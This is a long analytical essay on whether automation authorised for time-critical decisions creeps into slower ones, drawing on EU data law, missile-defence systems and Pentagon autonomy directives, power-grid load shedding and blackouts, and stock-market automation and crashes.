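In 2020, staffing affected how YouTube divided moderation between people and software. When the pandemic sent its reviewers home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled to 11.4 million between April and June, and many more appeals succeeded. Later that year, the company returned more decisions to people.

### The right to a human decision

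Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The right doesn't depend on how long a decision takes, so it applies to an instant loan refusal and to a benefit decision that takes a month. Volume does matter to the contract exception, because European regulators accept in their guidance that routine human involvement may be impractical when there is too much data to process.

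An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes, as the Dutch grants officials did. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reading, Article 22 can apply even when a machine's output is formally only advice, if people nearly always follow it.

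Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government promoted the act as a way to raise growth and save public servants' time, reasons that apply even when decisions aren't urgent.

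The EU may also loosen its own limit. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules and reduce costs for business, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before this becomes law. Under the Commission's wording, a company could automate such a decision without claiming that people were too slow to make it.

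## Did permission to automate missile defence stay there?

Unlike lenders and benefit offices, armed forces make both urgent decisions and decisions that take hours or weeks, so they are a better test of whether allowing one decision to be automated makes it easier to allow the next. Around 1980 the US Navy began installing guns that could fire at low-flying missiles by themselves, and much of what the US armed forces have automated since is on the public record.

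### Three systems in automatic mode

Phalanx is a ship's gun with its own radars and computer. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it works through the following steps unless somebody stops it:

1. A search radar scans the sky and sea around the ship.
2. The computer works out each object's speed and course, and ignores anything that is too slow, moving away or certain to miss.
3. A second radar tracks a target that qualifies, and the gun turns and fires up to 75 rounds a second.
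4. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the target breaks up. It then looks for the next one.

In manual mode the computer does the same work, but a sailor presses the button to fire. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in five seconds. In January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

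Phalanx assesses targets by speed and course, which don't show whose aircraft they are. During an exercise in 1996, an officer on a Japanese destroyer gave the firing order too early, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the American aircraft that was towing the target. Both crew members ejected safely.

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. The missiles can reach targets more than 100 kilometres away, so the crew may have several minutes to decide. Officers write rules beforehand based on a target's speed, height, direction and distance, and its reply to a radio request for identification. Paul Scharre, in his book *Army of None* (2018), describes four settings, of which only one, Auto-Special, lets the ship fire at whatever fits the rules unless somebody intervenes. A sailor can turn a key to prevent all firing. Officers therefore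 authorise firing in advance, and they can do so narrowly. For example, a captain might automate the response to fast, low objects from one direction and keep every other decision.

Patriot defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive at more than a kilometre a second. Aircraft usually leave more time, so the computer's classification affects how much time the crew thinks it has.

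### Aircraft that a computer classed as missiles

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's computer had classed the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. The criteria for that class were too broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

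The crew approved the shot, so there was a human in the loop. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their procedures. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The one-minute deadline applied only if the computer's classification was right. Because the Tornado was a friendly aircraft on its way home, the crew could safely have waited.

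Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The computer had reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the launchers were on standby, and an officer ordered the crew to make them ready in case the missile was real. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

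The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable interception in nine engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. With some 60 batteries monitoring those flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

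John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the crews after the war. He blamed the Army for automating tasks without considering what was left for the operators to do, and for training them in routine drills rather than in judging when the system might be wrong. Tests had revealed classification errors long before 2003, but the Army had not dealt with them adequately. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he still argued that people who supervise such a system need much deeper expertise than the Army was giving them.

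Within air defence, Patriot comes closest to a case of automation spreading from urgent decisions to slower ones. Methods and habits suited to ballistic missiles also influenced how crews dealt with aircraft, which often gave them more time to decide. But there is no sign that anyone in the Army decided that people no longer needed to judge aircraft. The computer misclassified two aircraft, and the crews followed the rules for the categories it had assigned.

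### The Vincennes

People can also misread a situation that the machine has measured correctly. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which had Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off the captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

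The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport. Investigators concluded that the crew expected an attack and, under stress, distorted the data to fit that expectation.

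An advocate of automation can reasonably say that the computer was right and the people were wrong, but whether the automatic setting would have spared the airliner depends on the rules the officers had written. The design also contributed to the error, because the large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and someone had to compare successive height readings in the middle of a battle. A better display would have reduced the time the crew needed and left the decision with them.

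A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg took a returning American fighter for a cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected. People and machines have both made fatal errors when they had to identify an aircraft within minutes, so the record doesn't show that people are generally safer in air defence.

### The Pentagon's rules in 2012 and 2023

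The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known by its number, 3000.09, was the Pentagon's first general policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, as FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reported at the time. The directive requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use, unless the weapon is exempt. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often take it for a ban.

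Missile defence was one of the exemptions in the 2012 text. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text and changed several of the exemptions.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of bases with people in them | Exempt from senior review, against time-critical or saturation attacks | The same, and the weapon may be somewhere else on a network |
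| Supervised defence of ships and vehicles with people aboard | Exempt for weapons on board, against the same attacks | The same, and for weapons elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt on operations, with no condition about the kind of attack |
| Targets under these exemptions | Anything except people | Objects only |
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets a person has chosen | Exempt, but on a drone they must not choose new targets if they lose contact | Exempt only if they have no mode intended for autonomous use |
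| Modified weapons | New tests after changes, and senior review if the new use falls outside the exemptions | New senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those approved |
| Limits on an attack | The time that the commander intends | The time and area that the commander intends |

The third row matters most for creep. In 2012 the exemption applied only to attacks that people were too slow or too few to handle. "Saturation" means that more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can deal with, so the rule already covered volume as well as speed. Ten years later, the exemption listed directly after it had no such condition, so a machine could defend a drone without senior review even if its operator had plenty of time.

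Under the exemption, an operator must still supervise the weapon, the target must be an object, and the weapon must go through ordinary approval. An attack on a drone is often as fast as an attack on a ship, so the missing words may make little difference in practice. The change also has an obvious explanation other than precedent, because a drone has no crew to defend it and by 2023 the armed forces planned to use many more drones than in 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update* reported that officials began the revision with outdated review processes and new AI programmes in mind.

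The other changes mostly have the opposite effect. A manufacturer that adds new target types to an approved weapon may now need senior approval again, which makes it harder to extend a weapon in small steps. The 2023 text also mentions non-autonomous weapons that are modified to become autonomous. Volokh's account of small steps suggests this kind of safeguard.

The 2012 text also uses "urgent" to mean that troops need a weapon soon, possibly within months, regardless of whether they will have time to decide when they use it. In cases of "urgent military operational need", the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

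### The same functions in weapons that wait

A loitering munition performs the same functions as Phalanx, but it can take hours to do so and operates over enemy territory. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, then dives on the radar without human approval.

Speed is a reason to automate part of a Harpy's attack. Radar crews switch their sets off when they expect an attack, so the signal might disappear before a person could approve the strike. But the decision to send a Harpy into an area can usually wait while an officer checks whose radars are there. Speed is a reason to automate only the last minute of the flight, and the officer who launches the weapon is responsible for the rest.

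Some slower weapons lost authority to act on their own as the years passed, when they should have gained it if missile defence had opened the way to them. Israel's later Harop carries a camera so an operator can choose the target and call off the attack. From 1982 the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships by itself after a long flight. Scharre reports that the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. One worry was that it might find the wrong ship.

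Jamming now creates pressure to automate weapons beyond missile defence. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that keeps them on course to a target after the radio link fails. Such a drone satisfies the 2012 rule on lost communications if its operator picked the target before losing contact, but not if the drone picks a new target afterwards. The two kinds of drone may differ only in their software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the US military already fields some weapons that could act alone but are semi-autonomous by policy. Somebody could remove that limit by changing a setting.

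### Who would fire Reagan's shield

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The best time to hit a long-range missile is the boost phase, while its engines are burning. The exhaust is easy to see, and the missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop ten warheads. But the boost phase lasts about three to five minutes, and engineers expected that a faster-burning rocket could cut it to about one minute.

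Much of that time is not available for a decision:

**time for people = boost phase − detection time − interceptor's flight time.**

Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the satellites need 45 seconds to confirm a launch, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 35 seconds to decide (180 − 45 − 100). An officer on watch could press a button in that time, but probably couldn't reach the president. If the Soviet Union built a rocket that burned for 80 seconds, the time left would be −65 seconds, so even an instant decision would come too late unless the interceptor was much closer.

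Senators raised the problem at a hearing in April 1984. Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he himself had not. Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a computer error made the Soviet Union think it was under attack. Robert Cooper, director of the Pentagon's research agency, answered but did not reassure him.

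The computer scientist David Parnas accepted that people would be too slow but denied that a machine would do better. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the programme because he believed that nobody could ever trust the software. He argued that engineers could not test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and that a battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. Another advisory panel, the Eastport group, answered that the problem was manageable if the system consisted of many loosely connected parts rather than one central program.

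In December 1987, Congress barred the federal government from supporting control systems for boost-phase and post-boost defences that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" (Public Law 100-180, Section 224). The post-boost phase, when the missile releases its warheads, lasts a few minutes. Section 224 requires a human decision in the phases with the least time, but does not cover the middle of the flight, which lasts around 20 minutes. The speed argument would suggest the opposite rule. The senators' questions suggest why Congress chose this one. A Soviet rocket that has just taken off might be carrying a satellite, and a space weapon that destroyed it by mistake could start a war.

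### Whether section 224 binds Golden Dome

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, revives much of Reagan's plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*, earlier US defences were meant to stop attacks by countries such as North Korea, while nuclear deterrence dealt with Russia and China. The new shield is supposed to protect the country from any enemy, and its proposed parts include interceptors in space. In a later paper, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that the first large payment from Congress was $24.4 billion and that Trump wanted the system fully operational before the end of his term.

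Section 224, as worded, probably applies to those interceptors. Its heading mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, but its text covers the whole federal government and refers to strategic defence against ballistic missiles in general. The notes to Title 10 of the U.S. Code summarise it without marking it as repealed, although they mark about ten neighbouring missile defence provisions as repealed in December 2024. Congress therefore had an opportunity to remove section 224 and did not. In 2017 Congress also told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a boost-phase layer in space, without saying who should decide to fire.

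A government lawyer could argue that the section lapsed with Reagan's programme, or that newer laws replaced it. Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* reported that the compromise defence bill for fiscal 2026 would make "a next-generation missile defense shield" part of national policy. But American courts are reluctant to read a general law as implicitly repealing a specific one, and an order to build a shield is compatible with a rule about who fires it.

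The more promising way around section 224 is to interpret "affirmative human decision" loosely. An officer who switches the whole system to automatic when an attack begins has made a decision, and may be of appropriate rank. If that one decision is enough, the section permits a human on the loop, or even a machine acting alone for the rest of the battle. If the section requires a decision on each missile, much of what Golden Dome's designers want is illegal. The Code doesn't specify which reading is right.

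According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a conference on 14 September 2026 that its control system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military can automate more of it as a threat speeds up. The peacetime setting satisfies both readings, but the setting for a large attack satisfies only the loose one, at least for interceptors in space.

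Gopalaswamy and Dant think a person could not decide on each shot. An orbiting interceptor can reach a missile only if it is close enough and the missile's engines are still burning. In a large attack, the system would have to assign hundreds of interceptors within seconds and decide which missiles to leave to later defences. They also note that the public contracts so far are for interceptors, satellites and launches, and that none mentions the rule for when a detection should lead to a shot. Twelve companies are to build prototype interceptors by 2028, under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion.

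Engineers are already working on Golden Dome's software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests checked the command system and its links between sensors and weapons. In September, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system.

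Section 224 has stood for almost 39 years, but that doesn't yet show that its limit would hold, because nobody could have put a working boost-phase weapon in space anyway. Golden Dome is the first programme likely to test it.

Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported in August 2026 that the control system could later go to US forces overseas. Those forces also deal with slow drones and unidentified aircraft, which can leave people many minutes to decide. If the software came with its automatic settings and commanders applied them to such targets, that would be a clear case of automation justified by speed spreading to decisions that people have time to make.

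### The rules and the talks by December 2026

In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive. Its purpose, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected that a hurried revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan.

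Congress may put parts of the directive into law, which would make them harder to loosen, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The bill emphasises human judgement and responsibility, but it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but doesn't specify what human judgement would involve.

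On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command by the count in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). The published reasons for it concern buying and building machines, although its name suggests a wide transfer of authority to them. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". US warships fared badly on cost in the Red Sea, where Gopalaswamy and Dant write that they defeated Houthi drones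 with interceptors costing a hundred times as much.

The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the latest date for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command, and 1 October 2027 for a first working version. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The plans are urgent in the sense of the 2012 waiver, because the Pentagon wants the weapons soon, but none of the stated reasons is that operators react too slowly. That fits the cost view better than the view that missile defence set a precedent, and it gives some support to the competition view.

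International rules have made less progress. Members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. They decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain undecided. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

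States are therefore at least two years away from agreeing on the narrow, written exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini want. Until then, each government can decide how far its permission to automate missile defence extends.

### The four conditions, and the missing evidence

Navies and armies automated missile defence because people were too slow, so it easily meets the first condition for creep. The exemption in the 2012 directive states this reason.

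The second condition is that the authority later covered decisions people had time to make. The 2023 exemption for protecting drones meets this condition on paper, because it applies however much time people have. Loitering munitions meet it in practice when they choose targets over several hours, but the Harpy did this from the start rather than gaining that role later, and with the Harop a person can choose the target. Patriot's rules for missiles were applied by mistake to aircraft that left people more time to decide.

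A link is easiest to trace in the directive, which lists the old and new exemptions one after the other. For loitering munitions, the only link is that they perform similar functions. Neither Bode and Watts's catalogue of air defences nor the American statement to the UN in 2020 connects a particular slow weapon to Phalanx or Aegis. Software that helps officers choose targets, such as Maven, began with analysing drone video rather than with missile defence.

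The case for creep is weakest on the fourth condition. The number of drones, the lack of a crew aboard them, jamming and cost all explain the later changes at least as well as precedent does. But they don't explain why the 2023 exemption left out the words "time-critical or saturation", when it could have covered the defence of drones and kept those words.

The drafting papers from 2022 would help to settle whether the directive is a case of creep. If they show an official arguing that drones needed no time condition because supervised defence of ships had worked for decades, it would be a small case. It would not count if they show that the drafters simply assumed every attack on a drone is fast.

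A list of the weapons exempted from senior review, showing how long each one's operator has to decide, would be even more useful. The Pentagon should already have most of this information, because the 2023 directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt before it is developed and again before it is used.

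## Did automation climb from seconds to days in power grids and stock markets?

Power companies and investment firms make decisions on almost every timescale. A grid company may have to disconnect a faulty line within milliseconds and may spend ten years planning a new one. An investment firm may respond to a price within microseconds and keep a share for decades. If automating fast decisions leads people to automate slower ones, they should have reused equipment or arguments from one timescale at the next slower one.

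### From milliseconds to years on the grid

| Decision | Time available | Who decides now | When and why people automated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a faulty line | Milliseconds | A relay | Early 20th century, for speed |
| Disconnect customers to stop a collapse | About a second | Relays, by preset rules | Mostly after 1965, for speed |
| Keep output equal to demand | Seconds | A computer | From the 1920s, for steadier control |
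| Share output among power stations | About five minutes | Software, which operators can override | From the 1950s, to save fuel |
| Choose which stations run tomorrow | A day | Software, which operators can override | From the 1960s, to save money |
| Build lines and power stations | Years | People, with the help of simulations | Not automated |

Speed stops being the main reason for automating at about the third row. When people use more electricity than power stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, or 50 in Europe. An operator at one station used to watch a frequency meter and correct the output by hand. Operators could do this, but not very steadily, so speed explains only part of the decision to automate it.

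The modern version, automatic generation control, has two functions, according to course notes from Iowa State University. It keeps the frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids on target, and it sends each generator signals that reflect cost and security. The same system therefore handles both a fast decision and a slower one.

In the 1950s, the utility Ohio Edison added a computer to its automatic frequency control to work out the cheapest way to share the load among power stations. Travers (1957), in *Automatic Economic Dispatching and Load Control*, reported that this gave the utility "efficient economic control on an automatic basis". If the frequency needed correcting, the correction overrode the cheapest plan.

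Twelve years later, *Automation developments in the control of interconnected electric utility systems* (Fiedler and Kirchmayer, 1969) described how engineers were extending computer control beyond this task, and credited the "rapidly increasing capability" of digital computers. But utilities had used analog computing for calculations and control since before the Second World War, and many were slow to replace it, according to *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* (Cohn, 2015).

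Power companies use software to choose which stations to run tomorrow because it finds a cheaper schedule than the old method, in which schedulers started the cheapest stations first. That method worked for decades, even though nobody could compare every combination in a day. With 100 stations that can each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰ combinations for a single hour.

### A second and a half to save an island

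When a grid breaks up, a region can become an electrical island that has to balance its own supply and demand. Suppose an island's customers use 10,000 megawatts (MW), while its generators can produce only 8,000 MW. Ignoring other effects, the frequency initially falls at

**60 × shortage ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity) hertz per second.**

H measures inertia as the number of seconds for which the energy in the generators' spinning parts could replace their full output. If H is 5, a reasonable value for a grid with many large steam turbines, the frequency falls at 60 × 2,000 ÷ (2 × 5 × 8,000) = 1.5 hertz per second.

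According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, much of the north-eastern grid begins to disconnect customers automatically when its frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. At 57.5 hertz, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. In this island, the frequency reaches 59.3 hertz after 0.47 seconds and would reach 57.5 hertz after 1.67 seconds.

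Relays on the local lines prevent that. At 59.3 hertz they disconnect customers using 1,000 MW, which halves the shortage and slows the fall in frequency to 0.75 hertz per second. At 59.0 hertz, 0.4 seconds later, they disconnect another 1,000 MW and the fall stops. Real relays and switches add a short delay. A fifth of the demand is now disconnected, but the other customers still have power and the generators are undamaged.

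No operator could do this in 1.67 seconds. Real events can be even faster. The task force found that in Detroit in 2003, the frequency fell at 2 hertz per second. But people still decide a lot beforehand, including the thresholds and the order in which neighbourhoods lose power.

### Twelve minutes in New York

A blackout that affected 30 million people on 9 November 1965 made automatic disconnection, known as load shedding, standard in the north-eastern United States. The Federal Power Commission (1965) traced the blackout to a relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. In 1963, when flows were much lower, engineers had set the relay to disconnect a line at about 375 MW, well below what the line could carry. By November 1965 flows averaged 356 MW, and the people running the system didn't know about the setting. At 5:16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the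 flow to that level, and the relay disconnected the line. Four parallel lines then overloaded and disconnected within about 2.7 seconds, and the power they had carried surged into New York State.

The relay followed an advance authorisation that no longer suited the conditions. The next failure was by the operator at Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, who had full authority to disconnect customers or separate from neighbouring grids. Southern New York and New England had 7 to 12 minutes before they went dark, but the operator made no "immediate clear-cut decision", in the commission's words. The instruments may have been unclear. The guidelines also called for keeping the grids connected if at all possible and gave no grid frequency at which to stop trying, whereas the reactor rule set a fixed 30 minutes.

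Twelve minutes might have been enough for an operator with a clear display and a rule to follow. The commission thought either automatic devices or better information and more precise guidelines could have confined the blackout, and it left the choice of "automation or informed judgment" to further study. Utilities in the region adopted both, installing automatic load shedding and requiring operators to be able to shed load manually within ten minutes.

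A later blackout in the mid-Atlantic states, described in a U.S. Senate hearing, strengthened the case for automatic load shedding. The grid there had only a limited amount of it and couldn't reduce demand quickly enough to save its generators.

### An hour in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour between the first important line failure near Cleveland and the loss of the line that set off the wider collapse. But the alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, and its staff didn't realise how weak their grid had become. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland before that line failed might have prevented the blackout, which affected some 50 million people.

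Once the cascade began, automatic load shedding operated in several states and provinces. New York alone disconnected more than 10,000 MW, but the power swings were so large that this probably couldn't have kept the city's power on. Relays also separated the north-east from the rest of the grid without human intervention, which protected the areas outside it.

The response shifted some authority to machines and some to people. The task force backed studies of automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, because Cleveland had no such system. It also asked legislators to protect operators from lawsuits if they cut off customers under approved guidelines, because fear of blame might make them hesitate. The grid's reliability organisation, NERC, told line owners to review a type of relay that can mistake a heavy load for a distant fault. This restricts what the relays may do on their own,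 even though they act faster than any person.

### Seventy-eight seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem rather than a frequency problem. Operators control voltage partly with shunt reactors, which are coils that lower it. Spanish operators switched these coils by hand. They had disconnected some shortly before the blackout, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 p.m. about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

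The voltage then rose quickly. The first large group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57, and two more followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, and by 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total generation lost at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds, and operators couldn't connect the remaining coils in time.

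Automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't help, because it was meant to correct a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage. Extra inertia, which slows a fall in frequency and so gives people and machines more time to respond, wouldn't have helped either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more of it.

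At first, people had time to decide whether to switch the coils, but within a minute they no longer did. How far the panel wants to automate this decision is less clear. Power Magazine lists automatic control of shunt reactors among the panel's recommendations, while Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports only that approaches "should be analysed in detail". EPRI, a power research institute, also found that the lack of automatic switching had made Spain slower to respond. But Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that such equipment can't replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations were required to provide.

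If Spain automates the coils, speed would justify a controller that acts only when voltage rises too fast for an operator to respond. If the controller also managed the slow voltage drift of an ordinary morning, automation would have spread to a decision that operators have time to make.

### What grid operators still decide

North America's grid reliability rules, mandatory in the United States since 2007, require certified people in control rooms. They define an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and power stations and local utilities must generally obey it. The rules don't forbid software from recommending commands.

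In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold stopped many power stations in Texas, and human operators shed load by ordering utilities to disconnect customers in stages. The grid's frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, barely above the 59.3 at which automatic shedding would have started, and then recovered. It was below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes below that level generators could have begun to disconnect. The power cuts lasted for days and many people died, but the operators kept the whole grid from collapsing.

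Artificial intelligence has so far entered control rooms mainly as an adviser. In 2025, California's grid operator prepared to test Genie, a program that reads reports about equipment outages and analyses them for engineers. AI4REALNET, a European research project due to run into 2027, tests AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks. Its designs range from an assistant that suggests actions to a system that acts under human supervision. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, announced that it would use Google's AI tools to help process a backlog of applications from new power stations, which can wait for years.

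### Orders, quotes and portfolios

In the late 1960s, the New York Stock Exchange had so much paperwork that it closed on Wednesdays for several months to catch up. In 1976 it introduced a system to handle the volume of trading. The system sent small orders electronically to the trading floor, where a person still carried them out.

Speed became a better reason to automate once many exchanges traded the same shares. US rules that took effect in 2007 generally prevent a trade on one exchange if another is displaying a better price. Prices can change within milliseconds, so brokers need software to choose where to send each order.

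High-frequency traders go further, using programs that offer to buy and sell thousands of shares and change those offers before anybody can take advantage of an outdated price. Economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied a price gap that opens briefly between a share fund and a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) on the same index. The gap typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed, and each had to keep up with the others, as the competition view predicts.

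This race has little effect on people who make slower decisions. A pension fund that plans to keep a share for ten years loses very little by taking another hour to choose it. Investors have automated such choices, but often before high-frequency trading existed. Vanguard opened an index fund to the public in 1976. The fund buys the shares in an index by rule, which is cheaper than paying managers to pick them. Robo-advisers, online services that choose a mix of funds for each customer, appeared around 2010 and also compete mainly on cost.

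Speed is a reason to automate a large investor's choice of exchange, but not the decision about how quickly to sell. Programs that divide a large sale into small orders may work for hours, and a person could decide every ten minutes how much to sell. The programs save the trader effort and keep other traders from noticing the sale.

### The 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computers calculated how much an investor should sell as prices fell. For example, a fund that holds $100 million in shares and wants to keep at least $90 million would sell a little when the market drops by 2%, and more when it drops by 5%. If many funds follow similar formulas, their sales lower prices, which leads to more sales under the same formulas.

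People carried out most of these trades and fell behind. The Brady report estimated that by the Friday before the crash the formulas had called for at least $12 billion of sales, but insurers had made less than $4 billion of them. Other traders knew that more selling was coming and sold first.

The fund managers had chosen their formulas without time pressure, in some cases years earlier, so being too slow was not their reason for automating. Their slow decision created an urgent one when everybody tried to act on it at the same time, which is nearly the reverse of automation spreading from urgent decisions to slow ones.

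### Thirteen minutes in 2010 and 45 in 2012

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to the two US market regulators, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a comparable earlier sale had taken more than five hours.

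Prices fell steeply within 13 minutes of the start. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders accounted for about half the trading in the contract but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Then the exchange's computer paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover, though many individual shares went on falling for a few minutes, and some traded for a penny. Prosecutors later won a conviction against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for placing deceptive orders, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

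Five seconds was long enough to interrupt machines trading contracts with each other and for other buyers to place orders, though it is too short for people to work out why a market is collapsing.

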